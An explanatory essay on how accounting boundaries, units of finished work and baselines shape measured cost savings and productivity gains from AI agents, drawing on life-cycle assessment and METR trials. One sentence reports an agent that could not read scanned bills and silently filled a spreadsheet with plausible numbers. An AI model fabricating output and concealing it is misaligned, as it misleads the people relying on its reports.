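# Accounting boundaries and the measured net benefit of AI agents

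## What an accounting boundary is, and how life-cycle assessment sets one

An accounting boundary is the line between the costs and benefits that a measurement counts and those it leaves out. For AI agents, where that line falls can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a company decides 1,000 refund claims a month. A clerk takes 20 minutes per claim, which at $45 an hour comes to $15 a claim, or $15,000 a month. An agent handles the same claims for $0.50 each, or $500 a month. The company saves $14,500 a month, or 97%.

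The arithmetic is correct, but the boundary includes only the clerks' wages and the bill for running the agent. The sections below test the 97% figure by moving the boundary outwards. The $14.50 saved on each claim would pay for 19 minutes and 20 seconds of a clerk's time, so the saving disappears if people spend that long per claim, on average, instructing the agent, checking its decisions and correcting them.

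### The human work around an agent

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal and carries out a series of steps towards it without a person directing each one. It can read files, search a database, run programs and send messages. The refund agent opens a claim, looks up the order, compares both with the company's refund policy and records a decision.

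People do a good deal of work around those steps. Before the agent handles its first claim, someone has to write the policy in a form it can follow, connect the agent to the order database and test it. Once it runs, supervision consists of instructing it, watching it, approving the larger payments and interrupting it when it goes wrong. Verification is the human check of a decision before the company accepts it, and correction is a clerk's work to fix or redo a decision that fails the check. Rework is putting a claim right after a wrong decision has passed, for example when a customer calls three weeks later. Residual errors are those that remain in accepted output, and they also cost money, through refunds to people with no right to one or customers who leave.

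The moment of acceptance separates correction from rework, though not everyone uses the words this way. In *ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software development with agents, "rework" means the time people spend on outputs that a reviewer has rejected, which is correction in the sense above. The model calculates the cost of review as the number of checkpoints times the average length of a check times the reviewer's full hourly cost. It calculates the cost of rework as the chance of a rejection times the average hours needed to fix one times the same hourly cost. Its description of human effort also includes supervising and specifying, but its equations have no separate term for planning, so the total can leave out a cost that the text acknowledges.

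### The net-benefit identity

The baseline is how people would do the work without the agent, at what cost and to what quality. Net benefit is the full cost of the baseline minus the full cost with the agent, plus any change in the value of the output:

$$N = B - (A + S + V + C + W + U + L) + \Delta Q$$

- *B* is the baseline cost, including the baseline's own checks and mistakes. Clerks get refunds wrong too, and a measurement that charges errors only to the agent is lopsided in its own way.
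- *A* is the agent's running cost: model usage and software fees.
- *S*, *V*, *C* and *W* are supervision, verification, correction and rework. Each is a number of hours times the full hourly cost of the person who puts them in.
- *U* is the share of the set-up cost that belongs to the period under measurement.
- *L* is the loss from residual errors, leaving out the repair hours already in *W*.
- *ΔQ* is a change in the value of the output for reasons other than errors, for instance because customers get an answer in a minute instead of a week.

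The 97% comes from setting *B* to $15,000, *A* to $500 and every other term in this identity to zero. Omitting a term gives the same total as setting it to zero, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether someone measured supervision and found none or didn't measure it.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) similarly defines the value of automating a workflow as labour time saved, errors avoided and new revenue, minus computing, tools, oversight and the expected loss from errors. The formula has no term for set-up. The paper hypothesises that oversight and expected losses often dominate in financial services.

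Two modelled examples give some idea of the sizes involved. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) starts from gross savings of about €1.69 million a year. It deducts 20% for supervision and 6% for errors, assuming that 3% of automated acts go wrong and that each costs twice as much as the handling it should have saved. About €1.25 million remains. The two deductions absorb 11.5% of gross savings in the optimistic scenario and 59% in the conservative one. Pessimistic assumptions about supervision and errors alone lower the ratio of savings to cost to 1.54, while pessimistic assumptions about the price and volume of model usage lower it only to 2.42. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) models nuclear licensing. For the most novel kind of regulatory question, it puts the agent's computing at $400 and the remaining human labour at $27,000.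 The inputs to both examples are assumptions, not measurements from a running system, but in both the running cost, the only agent cost inside a narrow boundary, affects the result least.

### A published figure with a narrow boundary

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task. The researchers could estimate costs for two of the agents, at $0.94 and $2.39 a task, which is 90 to 96% less.

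The $24.79 pays for a person's finished job, while the $0.94 and $2.39 cover only the agents' computing. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and the average costs include the tasks they failed. Some failures were also hard to notice. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible numbers without saying so. Wang and colleagues note that people may still have to verify agents' work, but their cost figures don't include that time. Even with the more expensive agent, the difference leaves $22.40 a task to pay for instruction, checking and repair.

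In the same study, freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% slower than those who used none, partly because they spent time verifying and debugging. This hints at how quickly that money could be used up, though I would not rely much on the slowdown. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster.

It is based on about three people, since a quarter of the 48 workflows involved AI and only a quarter of those were fully automated. The researchers add that these workers may have been less skilled. The agents are also old now (two ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), and newer ones fail less often.

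Narrow boundaries have remained in use since those models. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes coding agents working on two production systems and reports a cost of about $0.38 per merged code change, compared with $600 to $1,000 for an engineer, making the agents roughly 1,800 times cheaper. The engineer's cost is a fully loaded salary, while the agents' cost covers subscriptions, data feeds and computing but leaves out the hours people spend specifying and reviewing the work. The speed and cost ratios from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks raise the same problem.

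### How life-cycle assessment draws the line

Environmental researchers have argued for decades over where to draw this kind of boundary. Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is a method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. ISO, the international standards body, set out the framework in ISO 14040 (ISO, 2006) and confirmed the standard in 2022. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2023) reproduces the text as a draft national standard, including an example that compares paper towels with an air dryer for drying hands.

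A life-cycle assessment has four phases. In the goal and scope phase, the assessors state what they want to know and for whom, and decide what to compare. They compare paper towels and hand dryers for a fixed result, say 1,000 pairs of dry hands, because comparing one towel with one dryer would be meaningless. That quantity is the functional unit. For agents, the equivalent is the unit of comparison, the finished result used to compare two ways of working. In the inventory phase, the assessors add up the inputs and outputs per functional unit, including the paper or hot air and the pulp, electricity and waste behind them. In the impact assessment phase, they convert the inventory into effects such as global warming. In the interpretation phase, they work out which conclusions hold up, given the gaps and assumptions. They can return to an earlier phase at any point, and a surprise in the inventory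 often leads them to change the scope.

In LCA, the accounting boundary is called the system boundary. Assessors set it when they define the study's goal and scope, and it determines which processes count as part of the system. A dryer, for example, needs electricity, the power station needs steel, and the steel mill needs a power station, so the chain of inputs has no natural end. Under ISO 14040, assessors ideally trace every input back to something that comes straight from nature, such as crude oil in the ground. In practice they may stop where further work would not significantly change the conclusions, and they need a cut-off rule to decide where that is.

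Tillman, Ekvall and colleagues (1994), in *Choice of system boundaries in life cycle assessment*, noted that assessors must choose a geographical area and a time horizon, decide whether to count the making of capital goods such as machinery, and separate the product's life cycle from those of related products. Most of these choices also apply to AI agents. The time horizon determines whether an error that surfaces months later is counted, set-up work resembles a capital good, and a supervisor who looks after three agents at once is part of several product life cycles. Tillman and colleagues also concluded that processes outside the process tree, the chain of steps leading directly to the product, often influence the result more than details within it.

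LCA is a useful model for measuring an agent's net benefit because it also compares two ways of getting the same result when the chain of causes has no natural end, and its practitioners look for burdens that move from one stage to another. An agent that removes minutes of deciding but adds minutes of checking moves a burden this way. If the boundary includes only the deciding, the shift is counted as a saving.

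The same problem arises in measuring AI's own footprint. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the training logs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The final training runs, which developers usually report, took less than 4% of the computing. Experiments, failed runs, debugging and tests took the rest. For the main model, total computing was about 40 times that of the final training.

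### Where the likeness fails

LCA counts physical flows, such as kilograms of paper, which are the same whoever measures them. The minutes a clerk spends on a check, by contrast, depend on how tired, trusting or hurried the clerk is. Hours and losses also need prices before anyone can add them up. ISO 14040 states that science cannot reduce an LCA to a single score, because weighing one kind of harm against another requires value choices. The net-benefit identity does reduce everything to a single sum, so its prices include value choices, such as the company's estimate of what it costs to refuse an honest customer.

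People also change how they work when they use an agent. Wang and colleagues matched the steps in their freelancers' workflows and found that people working without AI agreed with one another on 84.0% of them. Those who automated the whole task agreed with the unaided workers on only 40.3%, because they had moved from building to reviewing and debugging. An assessor therefore can't hold the human part fixed and swap in an agent the way they would swap a dryer for a towel. Consequential LCA addresses some of this by predicting what happens when a product enters the market, while attributional LCA adds up the burdens that belong to the product as it stands. López-Rauhut and colleagues chose the attributional kind for Moshi.

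### Human labour in assessments of AI

ISO 14040 leaves room for labour. Its definition of a product includes services, and although LCA usually omits economic and social matters, the standard's introduction allows the approach to be applied to them. Yet nobody appears to have published an LCA of an AI agent that counts the hours of its human checkers at their full cost. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want LCA to become the normal way to evaluate machine-learning models, and their cost formula covers hardware, experimentation, training and inference (running a finished model). The calculator in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* covers energy, hardware, cooling, the local grid and water. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, does include labour, including that of people who verify outputs, but maps who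 does the work and where. Tubaro accepts that the concept loses some of its "accounting flavour".

Outside AI, Rocco and Colombo (2016), in *Internalization of human labor in embodied energy analysis*, counted the energy needed to sustain the workers who produce Italian goods and services. This raised the estimated energy use of washing dishes by hand by 62% and of using a dishwasher by 35%. They argue that LCA should always include labour.

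For AI, the closest attempts are carbon comparisons between people and models, and they contradict each other. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text. They assigned human writers a share of their annual emissions, about 1.7 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent an hour for a US resident. They excluded revision because, they argued, both kinds of text need it. The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk objected, in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, that such a footprint includes holiday travel and home heating, which are unrelated to writing, and that people run many queries to get one usable page.

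Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*. On 12 competitive programming tasks, coding with GPT-4 had on average 32.72 times the carbon footprint of coding by hand. For the human programmer, they counted only the electricity used by a laptop. This works out at emissions of about 1 gram an hour, roughly 1/1,700 of Tomlinson and colleagues' figure.

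Cheung and colleagues did include the human time spent giving the model hints and finishing its code, which they estimated by formula. On the two tasks where GPT-4's code still passed no tests after a hint, that time is about 17% more than writing the program by hand would take. But across all the tasks, human time is only about 1.3% of the AI-assisted footprint, because each hour adds almost nothing to it. If each hour counted as 1.7 kg, the AI-assisted footprint would be far smaller than that of writing by hand on the three tasks GPT-4 solved alone, but larger on three of the six tasks where a person had to finish the code.

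## Deciding what counts as one unit of finished work

The refund company's 97% saving compares the agent's $0.50 per claim processed with the clerks' $15. The agent decides 200 of the month's 1,000 claims incorrectly, so its $500 total cost works out to $0.625 per correct decision. Clerks decide 20 incorrectly, so they cost $15.31 per correct decision. The agent is therefore 30 times cheaper per claim processed but about 24 times cheaper per correct decision. If the agent spends three minutes on a claim, it processes 20 an hour for $10, while a clerk costs $45 an hour, so the agent looks only 4.5 times cheaper by the hour. An agent that took six minutes per claim, for the same $0.50, would look nine times cheaper by the hour, although the company would get nothing more for its money.

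Each figure suits a different decision, so anyone measuring should first state which decision the figure is for, as in a life-cycle assessment. Someone forecasting next month's model bill needs the cost per claim processed, because the company pays $0.50 whether or not the agent decides the claim correctly. Someone planning computing capacity may need hours of activity. A manager choosing between clerks and the agent needs the cost per correctly settled claim, because the company wants claims settled correctly whichever it uses.

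The unit also needs a standard and a date. A claim could count as "settled" when the agent records a decision, when the customer receives the money, or when 60 days pass without a complaint. Fewer claims meet the stricter definitions, so the same spending gives a higher cost per settled claim.

### Cost per accepted output

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, set coding agents to design circuits that run a language model. They accept a design only if it passes every check, including tests that the agent never saw. Their measure of cost divides the cost of all attempts by the number of accepted designs:

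$$\text{cost per accepted design} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{Y_1 + Y_2 + \dots + Y_N}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of attempt $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the design passes and 0 if it fails. The numerator includes the cost of failed attempts. If no design passes, the ratio is undefined, not zero.

One experiment shows how much the choice of unit matters. Some agents learned only that their circuit's output was wrong, while others learned which stored value had gone wrong first. Each group made 384 attempts and used about five hours per attempt. The first group produced 144 accepted designs and the second 295, so the first used 13.4 agent-hours per accepted design and the second 6.5. Counting only hours per attempt would have hidden the benefit of the more detailed feedback.

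The choice of unit can also change how models rank. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) measured the electricity that agents used on engineering tasks. In a typical attempt to repair a faulty simulation, gpt-oss-120b used the least energy, 8.6 kilojoules. But it succeeded in only 8 of 111 attempts, so it used 215 kilojoules per solved task. Flash-Next used several times as much energy per attempt but succeeded in 141 of 193, and used 95.7 kilojoules per solved task.

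Li and colleagues write the expected cost of a solved task as

$$E_{\text{success}} = E_{\text{pass}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,E_{\text{fail}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and the other two terms are the average cost of a successful and a failed run. When successes are rare, the failures account for nearly all of the cost, and it can pay to spend more on each run. On a harder kind of task, building a simulation from a specification, Flash-Next succeeded once in 48 attempts. With double the allowance of output it succeeded in 32 of 62, and the energy per solved task fell at least eightfold.

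For the refund agent, $p$ is 0.8 and every run costs $0.50, so the formula gives $0.50 + 0.25 × $0.50 = $0.625, as before. But the formula assumes that the company retries a failed claim at the same price, whereas here a clerk redoes it for $15. It also assumes that someone recognises each failure, and Li and colleagues note that it does not cover a wrong result that is accepted as correct.

That gap affects the refund agent. The five-minute check rejects 170 of the 200 wrong decisions and passes 830 decisions, 30 of them wrong. The running cost per accepted decision is $0.60, less than the cost per right decision. With no check, the company would accept all 1,000 decisions, and the cost would fall to $0.50. A more lenient standard makes the cost per accepted output look better, so the figure means little unless the standard is stated next to it.

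Strict standards also let errors through. When Wang, Li and colleagues tested 69 accepted designs on new inputs and conditions, 45 failed at least once within the run length the original tests required. The designs were right on most of the new tests (2,123 of 2,208 sequences), but if they had to pass every one, only 24 would be accepted and the cost per design would be 2.9 times as high for the same total spending. Software has a similar problem when code passes its automated tests but the project's maintainers would reject it.

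### The case for reporting failures separately

Some researchers deliberately leave failures out of the cost figure. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, 2026) gave one software task to five models running in seven scaffoldings, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They calculated cost only over runs that completed the task, reported the completion rate separately, and gave no cost where no run succeeded. They argue that a failed run delivers nothing and so has no cost per unit of work, and that averaging it with a successful run describes neither.

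The paper leaves out failed runs, although they typically used about twice as many input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) as completed runs. One passage gives medians of 181,806 for failed runs and 81,510 for completed runs, and another gives 170,937 and 83,600.

The study also compared giving agents their tools through a command line with giving them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a service sends the model a list of operations. Three of 19 runs failed under each method. Failed runs accounted for 12.9% of spending under MCP and 2.2% under the command line. Counting the cost of failed runs would have raised the cost per completed task by about 15% under MCP and 2% under the command line.

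That difference comes from six failed runs, which cost $0.41 under MCP and $0.06 under the command line. Alier Forment and colleagues say that six runs cannot show whether the interface or chance was responsible. Earlier, one MCP run had failed to log in because of a mistake in a configuration file, and counting it as a failure put the wasted share of MCP spending above 40%. The researchers fixed the mistake and repeated the run. With so few failures, one bad run can greatly change a ratio that includes them, and a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell that this has happened.

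Separate figures for the success rate and the price of a run are also more useful to a company whose failures cost a different amount. The refund company could combine them with its own cost of $15 for each claim that a clerk has to redo.

The argument for counting failed runs is that somebody pays for them. Suppose an agent completes ten easy tasks for $1 each and spends $5 on each of ten hard ones without finishing any. The cost per completed run is $1, but the customer has paid $60 for ten finished tasks, or $6 each. An agent can therefore look cheap because it fails on everything difficult. A careful reader could spot this from the completion rate, but people often quote the cost without it.

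A reasonable proposed convention is to publish the number of attempts, the number accepted, and the money spent on all attempts and on the accepted ones. Readers can then calculate the cost per accepted unit with or without the failures. The headline figure should include the failures, because that is closer to what a buyer pays.

### When the agent changes which tasks people do

Both practices assume that people do the same tasks with the agent as without it, but often they don't. Some software developers in a trial told METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, that they now attempted different kinds of task, ones that suited the agent. The measured time saving on those tasks may then differ from the gain in value.

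In May 2026 METR separated three measures of what it calls uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's productivity. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster a person could do the tasks that filled a typical day before AI. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer today's tasks would take without AI. *Uplift in value* is how much more the person's work is worth, allowing for changes in what they do. In Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the first two are ratios of time:

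$$\text{old} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad\qquad \text{new} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Task $j$ takes time $t^0_j$ before AI and $t^1_j$ after, and a person chooses to do it $x^0_j$ times before AI and $x^1_j$ times after.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Before AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

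- The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%.
- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%.

The uplift in value lies between the two, and its size depends on how well one kind of work substitutes for the other. If a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or 41%.

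The gain must lie between the two figures, for a reason that also applies to price indices. When prices change, people buy different things, so statisticians have to choose whether to price the old shopping basket or the new one. Here the hours each task takes play the role of prices. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of work and produced a third more of everything. They chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much to them, so the gain is at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer would need twelve hours to reproduce the new day's work exactly, so 50% more time is enough to match its value. A mix better suited to working unaided might match it in less time, so the gain is at most 50%.

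The gap between the two bounds widens as the speed-up grows. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after. Uplift on old tasks is 67%, uplift in value is 124% and uplift on new tasks is 200%. All three figures are for the same engineer on the same day, so a claim that AI "tripled" someone's productivity could be correct for time but much too high for value.

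The ordering depends on strong assumptions. Cunningham and Whitfill assume that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people divide their time to get the most value from it. METR adds that people must know how much AI speeds up each task. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI helps with documents, and spends the day on seven documents and two pull requests. That work would have taken nine hours unaided, so uplift on new tasks is only 12.5%, below the 33% for old tasks, and the value of the day falls by about 6%. People may also spend time on a tool to learn it, in which case any benefit comes later. There is also no agreed way to divide a day into tasks.

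### Tasks done only because they became cheap

"Cadillac tasks" is METR's name for work that a person takes on only because AI has made it easy. One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code, a coding agent, once it could produce a working app in a single attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, so the uplift measured on these new tasks is enormous. But the researcher had built almost no apps before, which suggests that the apps were never worth much compared with the effort of building them without AI.

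Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Judged by their old spending, someone who spent almost nothing on gold gains almost nothing. If they then spend 1% of their income on cheap gold objects, their new basket would have cost about twice their income at the old gold price, but they are not twice as rich.

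A company can make the same mistake with its agent. Suppose the refund agent also writes a personal follow-up letter to each of the 1,000 customers, and a clerk would need 20 minutes per letter, at a cost of $15. Counting the letters as another $15,000 a month of savings would be wrong, because the company never paid clerks to write them and would not send them without the agent. Their baseline cost is zero. In the net-benefit identity, they belong in $\Delta Q$, the change in the value of the output, at whatever the company thinks a letter is worth, which may be a few cents.

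### The estimate of a 17% gain

The choice of tasks affects a well-known estimate of AI's effect on the economy. In November 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 100,000 conversations with the model. They had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it took with help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes alone, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. Extrapolating to the US economy, they calculated that current models could add 1.8% a year to labour productivity growth for ten years.

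METR restates the calculation using two numbers, the wage-weighted share of work tasks for which people regularly use Claude (about 11%) and the speed-up on those tasks (five times). The gain in output is then 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard way of adding up efficiency gains across an economy. For a speed-up this large, the formula holds only if people keep spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks, and so do five times as many of them.

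Cunningham calculated how much that assumption matters when tasks that take 10% of a person's time become five times faster. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people shift their time to tasks that have become faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if the 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people need fixed amounts of each task) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
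| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 (Hulten's theorem) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

If people could switch entirely to the faster task, the gain would be 400%.

One reason METR gives that 17% could be too low is that the tasks come from O*NET, a US government list of what each occupation does, and so are old tasks. The logarithm in Hulten's theorem complicates this argument because it already assumes that people shift some time towards the faster work. If they did not, a fivefold speed-up on 11% of their time would give an uplift of 9.6% on old tasks, rather than 17%. So 17% is too low only if people shift more of their time than the theorem assumes.

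METR nevertheless thinks the estimate is probably too high, because O*NET entries are broader than typical requests to Claude. One entry covers a translator's work of reading documents and rewriting them in another language, while a typical request might be to translate a single paragraph into French. A fivefold speed-up on the paragraph doesn't imply a fivefold speed-up on everything in the entry. If people use Claude for the pieces where it helps most, or do more of those pieces because they are easy, the measured speed-up can be very large while the gain in value is very small. This looks like the stronger argument, because people have an obvious reason to choose the pieces where Claude helps most.

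Tamkin and McCrory warn that they could not see the time people spend outside the conversation, including time checking Claude's work. Their time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts.

In January 2026 Anthropic revised the figure to account for failed tasks. Multiplying the speed-up on each task by that task's success rate cut the annual gain from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for API use. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), the two figures drop to 0.8 and 0.6.

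Even this correction may be too small. If Claude cuts a one-hour task to 12 minutes with a success rate of 67%, about what Anthropic found in the app, scaling the logarithm of the speed-up by the success rate reduces it from 5 to about 2.9. But if the worker has to redo the failed third by hand, the average time is 12 minutes plus a third of an hour, or about 32 minutes, and the speed-up is 1.9. Anthropic's method suits a worker who knows in advance which parts the model will get right. The lower figure suits a worker who finds out afterwards, though it leaves out the time spent checking.

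### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked separate questions about speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked three questions, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work unaided, or how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire.

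The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, and by a wider margin. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would once have taken 30 times as long. That alone makes the week look 3.9 times as productive, even if the website matters little.

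The sample is weak. METR recruited respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and it paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. People with strong views about AI or unusual habits in using it may well have been more likely to answer.

There are also reasons to doubt the answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result, reported lower gains in value than any other group. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers and did not. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more.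 A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

So the medians are better evidence that speed and value differ than of how large either is. METR recommends that future surveys ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to the decisions about what AI is worth to the company.

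## Measuring what would have happened without the agent

The refund company's baseline so far is the $15,000 a month that it pays clerks to decide 1,000 claims. The baseline should also include the cost of checking the clerks' work and the cost of their mistakes. Colleagues spot-check 100 decisions a month at five minutes each, which costs $375. The clerks decide 20 claims a month wrongly, at a cost of $100 each, which adds $2,000. The full baseline is $17,375 a month.

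This correction helps the agent. On the new baseline, people can spend 22 and a half minutes per claim looking after the agent before the saving disappears, up from 19 minutes and 20 seconds on the old one, although that time now also has to cover the cost of the agent's mistakes.

### One boundary for both sides

A fair measurement counts the same kinds of cost for the agent as for the people who would otherwise do the work. After the five-minute check, 30 of the agent's wrong decisions still get through, and they cost $3,000. The clerks' errors would cost $2,000, so the agent adds $1,000. Leaving out the clerks' errors makes this extra cost look three times as large as it is. A vendor can bias the comparison in the agent's favor by including managers, office space and paid leave in the cost of the clerks but counting only the subscription fee for the agent.

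Costs that are the same with and without the agent don't affect the difference between the two totals, but they do affect the percentage saving, so a percentage needs to be calculated from complete totals. Suppose a payment processor charges $2 per claim in both cases, which comes to $2,000 a month. Including this charge leaves the difference at $14,500 but lowers the percentage saving from 97% to 85%.

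The baseline should also be what the company would do without the agent. If it would otherwise buy simple rule-based software that settles half the claims, the baseline is that software plus clerks for the other half, which leaves much less for the agent to save.

Baselines go out of date too. If the company timed its clerks in March and the agent in December, the result would mix the agent's effect with that of Christmas returns. And clerks who have stopped deciding claims may get slower at it, which would make the agent look better even if it had not improved. The company could avoid both problems by randomly assigning each claim to a clerk or the agent and observing both at the same time.

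### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran an experiment of this kind for METR. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large public codebases that the developers had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks, and on those they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

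Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts also forecast cuts, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

Because developers described the tasks before the draw, they could not pick easier ones for one side. Chance still made the AI tasks slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

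$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ is the forecast of the time without AI. The change in time due to AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$, which gives the 19%. Dividing the average times would have given 34%.

The developers recorded their own active time in two parts. The first ended when they submitted the code for review, and included understanding the problem, writing the code and testing it. The second covered the changes a reviewer asked for, and ended when the code was ready to merge. The recorded time therefore included the developer's own supervision, verification and correction. Both sides of the comparison faced the same standard, since the code normally had to satisfy the project's reviewers.

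The measurement left out the reviewers' time, the price of the software and any rework after the merge. These omissions could matter, because changes after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 minutes without, although that difference could easily be chance. If reviewers also needed longer to read code written with AI, the 19% slowdown understates the time lost by the whole project.

Measuring only time could also have left out some benefits. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. This might mean that they did more on each task, but it too could be chance, and more lines are not necessarily better. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A company that values easier work could count that in $\Delta Q$, the change in the value of the output, but it would need to explain how it priced it.

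The 19% figure is now out of date because it comes from a study of early-2025 tools. The researchers also warned at the time that developers on smaller or unfamiliar projects might see large gains. The finding about belief remains more relevant, because many published productivity figures still rest on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI.

### The follow-up and the people who left it

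METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, and each task was again randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial as an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent change in tasks per hour |
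|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

METR's post calls the middle result a "speedup of -18%", which could be misread as a slowdown, but the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present it as a finding that AI boosts productivity by 18%. That claim is too definite, because the figure covers only the ten returning developers and its interval includes zero. Even taken at face value, 18% less time per task means 22% more tasks per hour, not 18% more.

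METR distrusts the data mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

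Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on half of them and 50% on the rest. The true saving is 27.5%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves 5%, the trial measures 5%, however carefully the researchers randomize. Because of this effect, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers.

Logging time had also become harder. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they could not easily say how long either task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions, in which case the trial was no longer comparing the same unit of output.

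In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate from the remaining data how much of the gain was missing. TFD found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, deliberately choosing values that favour a large effect, and arrived at a speed-up of about 20%. This illustrates how selection could hide most of a gain. The estimate isn't an upper limit, because the missing tasks, such as the 20-hour tasks that developers kept back, may be well outside the range of those in the sample.

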